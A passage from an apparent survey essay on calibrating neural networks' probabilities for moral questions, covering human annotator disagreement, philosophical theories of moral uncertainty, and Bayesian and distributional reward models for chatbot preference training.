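Each test suits a different question. A confidence of 1.0 is correct if the question is which answer would win a large vote, and 0.6 is correct if the question is what the next person will say. Users of a benchmark that stores only the majority's answer are mistaken if they take a low ECE to mean that the network's probabilities reflect how divided people are.

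In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), Baan, Aziz and colleagues showed the problem on real data from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether each statement follows from a short text. One text said that an elderly woman crafts a design on a loom. Of the 100 people, 35 judged the statement "The woman is sewing" definitely correct, 34 judged it definitely incorrect and 31 chose neither. These disagreements are about language rather than values, but calibration is calculated the same way for both. Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with an "oracle" that outputs the share of people who chose each answer.

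| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Questions with all answers ranked correctly | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mean gap in entropy | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Mean total variation from the shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE in the table, at 0.25. It always picks the majority's answer, so its ECE equals the average share of annotators who disagreed with the majority. That share is high partly because ChaosNLI contains questions chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them.

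The last three rows are the measures that Baan and colleagues propose instead. The entropy gap compares how spread out the model's probabilities are with how divided people are. It can't detect swapped answers, since a model that gives 0.4 to the answer 60% of people chose, and 0.6 to the other, has the right entropy. The ranking score detects the swap but not errors in the size of the probabilities. Total variation, the distance between the model's probabilities and the observed shares, detects both errors.

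Temperature scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's calibration error as measured by ECE, but it barely changed the total variation. It reduced the number of extreme errors, but also the number of questions on which the model matched the shares almost exactly. This was a best case for the method, because Baan and colleagues chose the temperature using the test questions.

They drew 20 of the 100 answers to each question and used the shares in that sample as a prediction, to see what a good result would look like. Two such samples had nearly the same distribution of errors, with a KL divergence of 0.004, compared with 0.611 between a sample and the scaled RoBERTa. The comparison slightly favours the samples, because each sample's 20 answers were among the 100 being predicted.

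Their measures are applied to each question separately, which is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose 90% of people answer "wrong" to half the questions and 30% do to the other half. A network that always gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 is calibrated against the answers of randomly chosen people, but it is off by 30 percentage points on every question.

The stricter test needs many answers per question. Baan and colleagues call total variation a proper scoring rule, but with only one answer per question it rewards exaggeration. It then equals the probability that the model gave to the other answers, which is the same penalty that caused this problem in the earlier comparison of scores. On a 60/40 question, a model would do best by giving the more common answer a probability of 1.0. The distortion is negligible with 100 answers per question, but NLL or the Brier score is safer when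 there is only one.

Falk and Lapesa (2025) later applied this kind of test to moral material in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, using three data sets in which annotators identified the moral foundations or values in a text, such as fairness or honesty. RoBERTa matched the annotators' disagreement better when it was trained with a "soft" loss, which uses the spread of labels instead of a single label. But the annotators only identified which values a text expresses, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about whether the text is right.

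### Whose answers count

The share of people who hold a view depends on which people are counted. If 90% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size think the lie is wrong, the pooled share is 55%. A network that outputs 0.55 matches the combined population but is 35 percentage points off for each group. Baan and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their approach, noting that a single set of answers may contain subpopulations that the pooled shares don't represent.

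The target also depends on which annotators are recruited. If 70% of them come from the stricter group, the pooled share is 69%. If only 30% do, it is 41%, so the majority answer changes even though each group's judgments stay the same.

Giving the network each person's group would help it predict that person's answer. With the correct probabilities for each group, the average NLL falls from 0.69 to 0.41. But if a user asks whether the lie is wrong without naming a group, better predictions for each group don't determine which group's probability the network should give. Choosing a group, such as the people affected by an action, the citizens of a country or a panel of doctors, is partly a decision about whose judgment ought to count.

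### What 10,000 answers settle

More answers make the estimate of the share more precise. If 6,000 of 10,000 randomly chosen people say the lie is wrong, the 95% interval for the share is 60% plus or minus about one point, compared with about ten points for 100 answers. A Bayesian model of these data would assign a 0.6 probability to the next person answering "wrong". It would also assign a probability close to 1 to most people in the population giving that answer, but the data would not show whether the majority is right.

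The answers support the majority view only on the assumption that people are right more often than not, and no number of answers can test that assumption. If each person independently had a 60% chance of recognising the moral truth, a 6,000 to 4,000 split would favour the majority by a factor of 1.5 to the power of 2,000. But if the lie is not wrong and each person has only a 40% chance of recognising this, 60% of people would still be expected to answer "wrong". Every possible set of answers has the same probability under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability unchanged from the prior. Independence is also doubtful, since people learn their moral views from one another.

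### Uncertainty about what is right

Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether eating out is morally permissible. MacAskill and colleagues represent this kind of uncertainty with credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) in different moral theories.

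The share of a population that gives each answer doesn't reveal anyone's credence. If everyone were 60% sure that the lie is wrong and had to pick an answer, the vote would be unanimous. If 60% were certain that it is wrong and 40% certain that it isn't, the vote would be 60/40 even though nobody was uncertain.

For moral credences to be calibrated, 80% of the moral claims that someone gives 80% credence would have to be true. Moral realists, who hold that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, can accept this definition, because for them the frequency exists even if nobody can observe it. *Moral uncertainty*, an online reference entry from Effective Altruism Concepts, compares moral facts with mathematical ones, because both may be knowable by thought alone and people can still be unsure of them. The comparison supports the claim that moral credences make sense,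 but it helps less with checking them. A mathematician who gives 80% to each of a hundred conjectures can count how many turn out true as proofs and refutations come in, whereas ethics has no procedure that settles disputes with comparable authority.

Even if we knew the moral truth, counting how many of someone's moral verdicts were true might not show whether her credences were reasonable. Suppose she has credence 0.8 in each of a hundred verdicts only because she has that credence in a theory that implies them all, and suppose the verdicts are true only if the theory is. Then her success rate will be either 100% or 0%, and neither result shows that 0.8 was unreasonable. The Bayesian guarantee of calibration doesn't help, because it averages over many draws from the prior and there is only one moral truth.

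Even when the answer depends on values, credences should at least be coherent. Nobody should give "lying is always wrong" a higher credence than "this lie is wrong". The factual parts of a value-laden question can also be checked against the facts, including Alice's estimate of how many children the nets protect and a network's probability that the friend will find out about the lie.

### If moral judgments are not beliefs

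The realist's answer assumes cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs. Non-cognitivists hold that these judgments are desires or similar attitudes, which makes it unclear what a credence of 0.8 in a moral claim would be.

*Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (Smith 2009, first published in 2002) turned this into a challenge. *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman 2003) summarises the three ways Smith says evaluative judgments can vary: certitude is how confident one is, robustness is how stable that confidence is under new information, and importance is how much one thinks is at stake. Michael Ridge, for example, is more certain that pain is bad than that white lies are permissible. Somebody else might be quite sure that breaking a small promise is a minor wrong, and only slightly inclined to think that eating meat is a grave one. A cognitivist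 can say that this person holds the first belief more confidently, even though it is about a smaller wrong. But a desire seems to have only its strength, which can represent certitude or importance but not both.

In *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of the same book, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) examine several replies. Lenman argues that to be unsure whether lying is wrong is to be unsure whether an improved version of oneself, say a fully informed and clever one, would disapprove of it. Certitude is then the strength of an ordinary belief about the improved self, and importance is the strength of that self's disapproval. This would give moral credences a factual target, though a hypothetical one that nobody can observe. The objection is that one can be certain what the improved self would approve of and still doubt whether it is right.

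Ridge tries to capture this remaining doubt by adding a second component, how strongly a person desires to do what such an adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. But then falling in love would make her less certain about morality just because some of her other desires had grown. Measuring the desire in absolute terms has a similar problem, since depression can weaken all of a person's desires without changing her moral opinions.

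In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) treats certainty that something is wrong as the strength with which a person favours blaming people for it, and the seriousness of the wrong as the severity of the blame. Being very sure that something is a minor wrong is then strongly favouring mild blame for it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that depression also weakens favouring, and that favouring has no natural maximum to correspond to a credence of 1. Sepielli sets the maximum by analogy with probability, where one is certain that some event or other will happen. Similarly, one is fully in favour of "blaming or not blaming". MacAskill and colleagues find it absurd that somebody who is nearly certain that breaking promises is wrong should therefore prefer "blaming or not blaming" to blaming.

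*Attitudinal Ambivalence* instead reinterprets moral doubt as being pulled in two directions, and argues that this state calls for a different response than uncertain belief does. If that is right, asking whether moral doubt is calibrated is a category mistake, like asking whether mixed feelings about a job offer are accurate. MacAskill and colleagues conclude only that non-cognitivists are still struggling to find a plausible account. The dispute changes little for somebody testing a network, because none of these views provides an outcome to count.

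### Acting on moral credences

People have to act before such questions are settled. The rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend as a default is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness averages this over theories:

EC(a) = C(T₁) × CW₁(a) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(a)

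where C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a under it. The formula has the same shape as the posterior predictive, with theories in place of weights.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers a lie that would avoid trivial social awkwardness. The agent has a credence of 1/3 in Kantian ethics, under which lying is a serious wrong, and 2/3 in utilitarianism, under which the lie does slightly more good than telling the truth.

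| Option | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

The rule recommends telling the truth, although the agent thinks it more likely that she ought to lie. MacAskill and Ord defend this rule in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* (2020) against two alternatives: acting on the theory one finds most credible, and choosing the option most likely to be right. Both would recommend lying here and ignore how much worse one possible mistake is than the other.

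The rule requires a common scale for all the theories, which is controversial. It is also very sensitive to small credences. With Baker's numbers, any credence in Kantian ethics above 1/111 (about 0.9%) rules out the lie. Raising the credence from 0.5% to 1.5% therefore changes whether the rule permits the lie, and no outcome can show which credence is calibrated.

### Fanaticism

Critics call the extreme form of this sensitivity fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. Under utilitarianism, which has 99% credence, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. Under a version of deontology, an ethics of duties, which has 1% credence, they score −10,000 and −1,000. The expected values are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, and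 the theory with 99% credence has no influence on the choice.

They propose aggregating with a median weighted by credence, or with a mean that leaves out the extremes. The median would send the robot left, and they prove that it is never fanatical. But it ignores the size of the stakes. In Baker's example it would recommend the lie, however terrible lying was under the theory with one third of the credence.

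Part of Szabo and colleagues' case against fanaticism depends on their definition of a credence as the extent to which a society advocates a theory. They object that the robot disregards the view of nearly all the people it serves, which is a strong objection if 1% is a share of the population. If 1% is instead the probability that the theory is true, giving it weight resembles insuring a house against an unlikely fire, and the complaint that the result is undemocratic is much weaker. The extreme cases remain troubling on either reading, since a theory with a credence of one in a billion could still determine the decision if the stakes it implies are large enough.

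Infinite stakes pose a worse problem, because the expected choiceworthiness of an option is undefined if an agent has some credence in a theory that gives it infinite value and some in a theory that gives it infinite disvalue. MacAskill and colleagues reply that ordinary decision theory has the same problem with tiny chances of enormous payoffs, and that a solution there will probably work here too.

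Baker doubts this. One solution in ordinary decision theory is to cap how much an agent can value anything. But a moral theory comes with its own values, and in some theories every additional happy life adds as much value as the one before. An agent with any credence in such a theory can't cap the value it assigns without replacing it with a different theory. A more refined arithmetic for infinities makes the sums well defined but still lets infinite stakes swamp finite ones.

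Another remedy is to rescale the theories' scores so that they have equal variance. With the two options in Baker's example, each theory then gives +1 to its preferred option and −1 to the other. The lie wins by 1/3 to −1/3, because a difference of 110 now counts the same as a difference of 1. Baker thinks the remedy isn't worth this loss of sensitivity to stakes.

Luca Zanetti, writing for the London School of Economics, questions the analogy behind the reply by MacAskill and colleagues. Risk analysts treat aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differently, so treating moral uncertainty differently from both need not be arbitrary. He suggests treating the choice of scale the way scientists treat uncertainty about which model to use, by comparing several rescalings and choosing an option that does reasonably well under all of them. This rules out options whose appeal depends on one low-credence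 theory and one particular scale. The precaution seems sensible, although somebody still has to decide which rescalings to include.

### Why a posterior over weights is not a moral credence

If a Bayesian neural network's training data are people's answers to moral questions, its likelihood is the probability of those answers. Its posterior then describes which weights predict the answers well, rather than credences in moral views. After 10,000 answers to the question about the lie, nearly all the sampled networks will output about 0.6. In the entropy split, this is 0.97 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and almost no epistemic uncertainty. The low epistemic uncertainty applies to the share of people who give each answer, so a user would be mistaken to read it as moral certainty.

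Weight settings don't correspond to moral theories either. Two settings can compute the same function, and one setting can reproduce the answers of both Kantians and utilitarians. Researchers could build a model in which the moral truth is a separate unknown quantity that influences what people say. Its posterior would include a moral credence, but as the example of the 60% and 40% reliabilities showed, the data might not change that credence.

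Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, kept the credences outside the networks. They fine-tuned a language model on three data sets meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and combined the outputs by expected choiceworthiness. They weighted the theories equally by hand, citing a survey in which 32%, 31% and 37% of philosophers supported consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The credences therefore came from shares of a population again, this time of philosophers.

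Takeshita and colleagues' system also had to turn probabilities into moral scores. They note that a probability is not itself a choiceworthiness, but for deontology they used the network's probability that an action is permissible as the action's score. This merges certitude and importance, which Smith distinguished. A network can assign a 99% probability that stealing a pencil is wrong and a 70% probability that eating meat is wrong, but if both are wrong, eating meat may be far worse.

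## Experiments on moral judgments and preferences

Most experiments on moral questions keep the network's weights fixed and put a probability distribution over the labels or outputs instead. They are therefore weak evidence about posteriors over weights, even when their methods are described as Bayesian.

### Votes on 32,000 anecdotes

On one Reddit forum, people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects 32,766 of these anecdotes with 626,714 votes. Voters blamed the poster in 29.8% of votes and the other person in 54.4%. They could also answer that everybody was wrong, that nobody was, or that they needed more information. The median anecdote has eight votes. A second part, the Dilemmas, has 10,000 pairs of short actions, and at least five crowd workers judged which action in each pair was less ethical.

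If a softmax gives "the author is wrong" a probability of 0.5, half the voters may be expected to choose that answer, or the network may be unsure whether all of them will or none. To separate these cases, Lourie and colleagues have the network output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible vote shares. Each score z_j becomes a positive number α_j = e^(z_j). The mean share of answer j is α_j divided by the sum of all the α's, exactly the softmax value. The sum determines how tightly the distribution concentrates around that mean. With two answers, for example:

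| α for the two answers | Mean share | Probability that five voters all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 83% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.5 | 7% |

Training maximises the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood, which is the probability of the observed vote counts. An anecdote with one vote provides no information about the concentration (the sum of the α's), because the probability of that vote equals the mean share of the chosen answer whatever the concentration is.

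The weights are fixed here, and the concentration is one of the network's outputs. It reflects how much vote shares vary among training anecdotes that the network treats alike, so it partly captures what the network has not learned. But it need not be lower for an unfamiliar anecdote. If the network memorises its training anecdotes, its predicted distribution over the shares will also become too narrow, since the likelihood of any one set of votes is highest when the distribution puts all its probability on the observed shares.

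Lourie and colleagues compared training methods using RoBERTa and BERT, a 2018 language model. The table gives the cross-entropy (lower is better) against the vote shares on development data.

| Training | BERT, anecdotes | RoBERTa, anecdotes | BERT, dilemmas | RoBERTa, dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on the majority's answer | 1.081 | 1.043 | 0.604 | 0.578 |
| Softmax on vote shares | 1.053 | 1.027 | 0.594 | 0.570 |
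| Dirichlet on vote counts | 1.059 | 1.027 | 0.595 | 0.570 |

The network with a Dirichlet output did better than one trained on the majority's answer, but so did an ordinary softmax network trained on the vote shares. The improvement therefore seems to come from using all the votes. Cross-entropy depends only on the mean shares, so this comparison can't show whether the concentration separates disagreement from model uncertainty. A direct test would check whether the network's errors are larger where its α's are small.

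They also estimated the best possible score by treating the labels in a Bayesian way. They fitted a Dirichlet prior to the votes, computed a posterior for each anecdote's true shares, and averaged the loss of a predictor given those shares, which came to 0.735 for the anecdotes. Predicting the overall shares of the five answers for every anecdote would score about 1.13, if those shares stay similar when each anecdote counts equally. RoBERTa's 1.027 would then close only about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and the estimated best score. (The paper lists 1.609 for a baseline of this kind, the same as uniform guessing, which is hard to reconcile with such uneven shares.) On the dilemmas, RoBERTa closed about 60% of the gap between a coin flip, at 0.693, and the estimated best score of 0.495.

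Larger language models did worse on the same votes. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) compared the human judgments with the answer probabilities of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. They reduced the anecdotes to a right-or-wrong question, so a 50% answer scores 0.693 on both parts. Only the outputs are probabilistic in this study.

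| Model | Dilemmas, before | Dilemmas, after | Anecdotes, before | Anecdotes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

All three models initially did worse than a coin flip on the dilemmas, and after fine-tuning only Llama did better than one, by a small margin. Senthilkumar and colleagues emphasise larger improvements, of up to 32%, in the Dirichlet-multinomial loss. That loss depends on the sum of the α's. Ordinary language-model training leaves this sum arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score changes the sum but not the probabilities.

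### Dropout and trolley problems

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) used dropout on newer models in *Dropouts in Confidence*. They tested 32 open language models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The dilemmas vary along nine dimensions, including the number of people, their age, and whether they are crossing legally. The model answers "1" or "2", and its scores for these two tokens give the probability of each answer.

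Kwon and colleagues left the trained weights unchanged and switched on dropout in the attention layers, setting a random 5% or 10% of the attention values to zero. The variational argument for Monte Carlo dropout doesn't cover this, because it requires the model to have been trained with the same dropout.

One number per dimension summarises the preferences of people and models. For example, if people spare the younger group in 75% of dilemmas that differ only in age, the effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. A model's score is the Euclidean distance between its nine effects and the human averages, so a lower score means its preferences are closer to people's.

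| Model | No dropout | 5% dropout | 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.663 | 1.300 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.419 | 1.405 | 1.419 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 1.066 |
| Mean of all 32 models | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.16 |

With 10% dropout, 24 models moved closer to the human averages, seven moved further away and one stayed the same. Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence can make models' decisions more consistent with human moral intuitions.

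Their entropy measurements don't establish this. The formulas look like the usual split of total entropy into conditional entropy and mutual information, but they average over scenarios instead of over weights for one fixed input. A model with fixed weights and no dropout can therefore have high mutual information, even though there is no uncertainty about its weights. For example, the mutual information is 0.92 bits if the model gives "1" a probability of 0.99 in half the scenarios and 0.01 in the other half, and zero if it answers "1" to everything.

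Dropout raised the total entropy and the mutual information but left the conditional entropy almost unchanged. Conditional entropy measures the average uncertainty within a single dilemma, so answers were on average about as confident as before. The rise in mutual information could mean that random dropout pushed the answers to different scenarios in different directions, or that it weakened a tendency to choose one case number. Measuring epistemic uncertainty would require running the same dilemma many times.

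The distance can also shrink because a model's choices become more random. Suppose the human effects on two dimensions are 0.5 and 0.1, and a model's effects are 0.9 and −0.5.

| Model | Effects | Distance from the human effects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 and −0.5 | 0.72 |
| Answers at random half the time | 0.45 and −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Always answers at random | 0 and 0 | 0.51 |

Answering half the dilemmas at random halves the model's distance from the human averages, but its answers still favor the wrong side on the second dimension. Answering every dilemma at random also gives results closer to the human averages than the original model's. A control that mixes in random answers without dropout would show how much of the improvement in the real models comes from randomness alone.

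A distance of zero wouldn't establish calibration either. If people spare the younger group 75% of the time in every dilemma about age, a model could match their effect of 0.5 and still be overconfident in every dilemma, by sparing the younger group with probability 1 in three quarters of them and probability 0 in the rest.

In a blind comparison on 100 questions, Kwon and colleagues asked three people to judge the same cases as Qwen3-1.7B, the model whose distance fell most. With dropout, the mean squared error between the model's answers and the people's fell from 0.369 to 0.263. If answers range from 0 to 1, always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, so the model still did worse than a constant answer.

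Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that dropout worsened the match on some dimensions, such as age and species, and makes a model's decisions more variable. They would prefer models to learn moral uncertainty from data that reflect cultural norms.

### Moral foundations in tweets, posts and arguments

A deep ensemble is the closest that any of these studies comes to a posterior over weights. Falk and Lapesa trained five RoBERTa networks on the annotators' majority labels and averaged their predictions. They compared this ensemble with a single RoBERTa trained, by minimising the KL divergence, to match the share of annotators who chose each label. The texts were 35,000 tweets, 16,000 Reddit posts and 9,000 arguments, usually with three to five annotators each. The table gives the correlation between the entropy of the annotators' labels and the entropy of the predictions.

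| Data set | Total variation, ensemble | Total variation, trained on shares | Correlation, ensemble | Correlation, trained on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 0.134 | 0.122 | 0.155 | 0.253 |
| Reddit posts | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.291 | 0.407 |
| Tweets | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.505 | 0.535 |

The single network did better on both measures for all three data sets, though the difference in total variation on tweets was tiny. On tweets, the ensemble did better by another distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.139 against 0.153). The ensemble also predicted the majority label slightly better on all three data sets. On the Reddit posts, training on shares often left too much uncertainty where the annotators agreed.

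The two methods also differed in their training labels, so these results don't show that averaging over networks is useless for this task. The ensemble was trained on majority labels, without information about how the annotators split, so it could match their disagreement only where the majority label was hard to predict from the text. Training an ensemble on the shares would show what averaging adds.

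Falk and Lapesa also tried Flan-T5, a language model that writes its labels as text. Asking it how many annotators out of 30 would choose each label worked fairly well, with a total variation of 0.118 on tweets. Training it on every individual annotation and then sampling 30 answers did worse, at 0.219, and the entropy of those answers had almost no correlation with human disagreement (0.003).

A model that predicts the majority label well can still represent some people badly. Among the tweet annotators, individuals' agreement with the majority ranged from 0.49 to 0.75 in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) instead trains classifiers to predict each annotator's labels, using an added layer that represents differences between individuals. This separates consistent differences between people from the noise in each person's answers.

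In *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (Di Sipio, 2025), "ethical" refers to the model's ability to answer "I don't know" when its confidence is low, and the paper contains no moral questions. Di Sipio treats some weights as random, using sampling or a Laplace approximation for the last layer. The tests use a data set of iris flowers, 30 questions such as what the capital of France is, and a commonsense benchmark. On the commonsense benchmark, the Laplace approximation changed calibration only modestly.

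### Bayesian labels with one true answer

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied Bayes' rule to the labels. They combined more than 250,000 annotations of moral foundations in about 100,000 tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. Their model assumes that each text has one true category z and that each annotator j reports category y with a probability θ_j that depends on the true one:

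P(z = k) ∝ π_k × θ_1(y₁ | k) × θ_2(y₂ | k) × …

Here π_k is the overall share of category k. Both the shares and the annotators' reliabilities have Dirichlet priors. With two categories, the prior mean probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is 80%.

This model treats disagreement as error. If ten annotators are each right 80% of the time and the categories are equally common, a 6 to 4 split gives the majority's category a probability of 94%. With 100 annotators who are each right only 60% of the time, a 60 to 40 split gives it 99.97%. The posterior over the true category becomes nearly certain even though the annotators remain divided. As with the 10,000 answers about the lie, we can't test from the data whether annotators are mostly right, so only the prior supports that assumption.

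The assumption is more reasonable for judging whether a text expresses concern about fairness than for judging whether an act is wrong. Skorski and Landowska's comparison of people with language models still calls for caution. They report that Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the top 25% of annotators. The models missed 19.4% of moral content on average, compared with 52.7% for people, but had a somewhat higher false alarm rate (16.1% against 10.1%).

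Each language model was counted as an additional annotator in the calculation, so its answers helped determine the true categories used to score it. This matters most for the news passages, which have only 1.3 human annotations each on average. Suppose one person labels a passage as having no moral content and the language model labels it as having some. If the calculation estimates their reliabilities at 80% and 90% respectively, and moral content is as common as its absence, the model's answer has a 69% probability of being correct. The three models ranked above 97% or 98% of people at detecting care and harm in these passages. Estimating the true categories from human annotations alone would remove the advantage a model gets from influencing them, but the estimates would be uncertain with so few annotations per passage.

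The language models answered only "true" or "false" for each foundation, so the study measures their accuracy but not the calibration of their probabilities.

### When opposed groups look like indifference

Companies train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Further training then makes the chatbot produce responses with high scores. The usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model,

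P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where u(a) is the score of response a. If everyone is indifferent and chooses at random, half of the comparisons favour a and the best fit is u(a) = u(b). If half the population strongly prefers a and the other half strongly prefers b, the comparisons and the fitted scores are the same.

A Bayesian reward model has the same problem. Suppose the difference between the two responses' scores has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the comparisons split evenly. Under a Laplace approximation, the posterior variance after n comparisons is 1/(1 + n/4), which gives a standard deviation of 0.20 for n = 100 and 0.02 for n = 10,000. The posterior concentrates on a difference of zero, which means the responses are rated equally good. With enough data, the members of an ensemble of reward models would also converge on equal scores, so the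 spread of their predictions would not show that people are divided.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training on users' choices makes the chatbot omit the grant, although the information would greatly help the minority who need it.

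They proved that with unlimited data, and with all pairs compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their average win rate against the alternatives. Social choice theorists call this rule the Borda count. The reason is that at the best fit, apart from a small penalty on large scores, every response a satisfies

Σ_b P_model(a preferred to b) = Σ_b P_observed(a preferred to b)

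The left side increases with a's score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

This can reverse a majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A has an average win rate of 60% and B has 70%, so B gets the highest score even though most people prefer A to everything else. Solving the equations gives these probabilities:

| Comparison | Share of people | Fitted Bradley–Terry probability |
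|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model is miscalibrated on the very comparisons that it learned from, and more data would not help because the likelihood is wrong.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to rank B last, B's average win rate would drop to 40% and A would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the choice of a preference-training objective as a choice of voting rule, and therefore as not value-neutral. It also mentions that, unlike in ordinary voting, a chatbot has a vast range of possible responses and the data change as the model does.

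### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy gives each response a distribution of scores. In one version the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. A second version gives probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. The weights are fixed in both, and Siththaranjan and colleagues state that the spread doesn't represent uncertainty from limited data. It is closer to aleatoric uncertainty, since it can remain however many comparisons the model has.

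A single evenly split comparison is compatible with any value of σ, so the model has to learn σ from comparisons with other responses. Suppose responses a and b both have a mean of 0, but a has a standard deviation of 5 and b has a standard deviation of 0.1. Response b almost never beats a response with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, while response a beats it 42% of the time.

The formula draws the two scores independently, even though the same person judges both responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method using only comparisons can recover even the order of average utilities in every case.

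The first test used artificial alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, it is twice the number in half of the judgments and zero in the other half. The alternative 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than 0.7, but its win rate is only 50%, compared with 80% for 0.7. Ordinary preference learning ranked the alternatives by win rate. The new method correctly gave the alternatives above 0.8 a wide spread.

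They then used a public data set of chatbot responses in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't specify which criterion applied. The table gives r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, so a lower value means that hidden context has a larger effect on the scores.

| Training comparisons | r², mean and spread | r², fixed set of scores |
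|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected that the combined data mix two criteria. But on the helpfulness data alone, one version attributed 11% of the variation to hidden context and the other 37%, so these percentages should be compared only within a version.

The spread also helped with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The ordinary reward model trained on both criteria scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Without using the spread, the two new versions did worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Ranking responses by a pessimistic score, based on the bottom 1% of each distribution, lowered the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. With this change, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.4% to 66.4% in the first version and stayed at 66.2% in the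 second. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran this 2023 test on reward models and did not train a chatbot on the new scores for it.

An ensemble of such models could represent both kinds of uncertainty by splitting the variance as in regression. More comparisons should reduce the disagreement between the members' means, but the spread within each member would remain unless the model learned who was judging, or by what criterion.

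### The wording of the question

A model's answer to a moral question can also depend on how the question is phrased. Kwon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oh and Demberg, who found that minor changes to the description of a dilemma altered language models' answers and how close they were to human preferences. Kwon and colleagues also tested this themselves by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "Option A" and "Option B". Dropout still reduced the distance to the human averages for most models, but by different amounts than with the original labels. The reduction shrank from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.2-3B and grew from 0.29 to 0.53 for Qwen2.5-3B. Because the labels carry no moral content, these differences are a reason for caution about ranking models based on a single format.

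A confusingly worded question can also make a model's moral judgments look wrong. Senthilkumar and colleagues asked which of two actions was less ethical, "Yes for Action 1 or No for Action 2". In one pair, Action 1 was posting amateur work on a piano forum, and Action 2 was being angry at a boyfriend for not trusting the writer about where she was. Mistral gave "Yes" a probability of 95%, although 80% of the human annotators had chosen Action 2. Mistral's answer may reflect a different judgment of the actions or a misinterpretation of "Yes". Repeating the question with the actions swapped would help distinguish these explanations.

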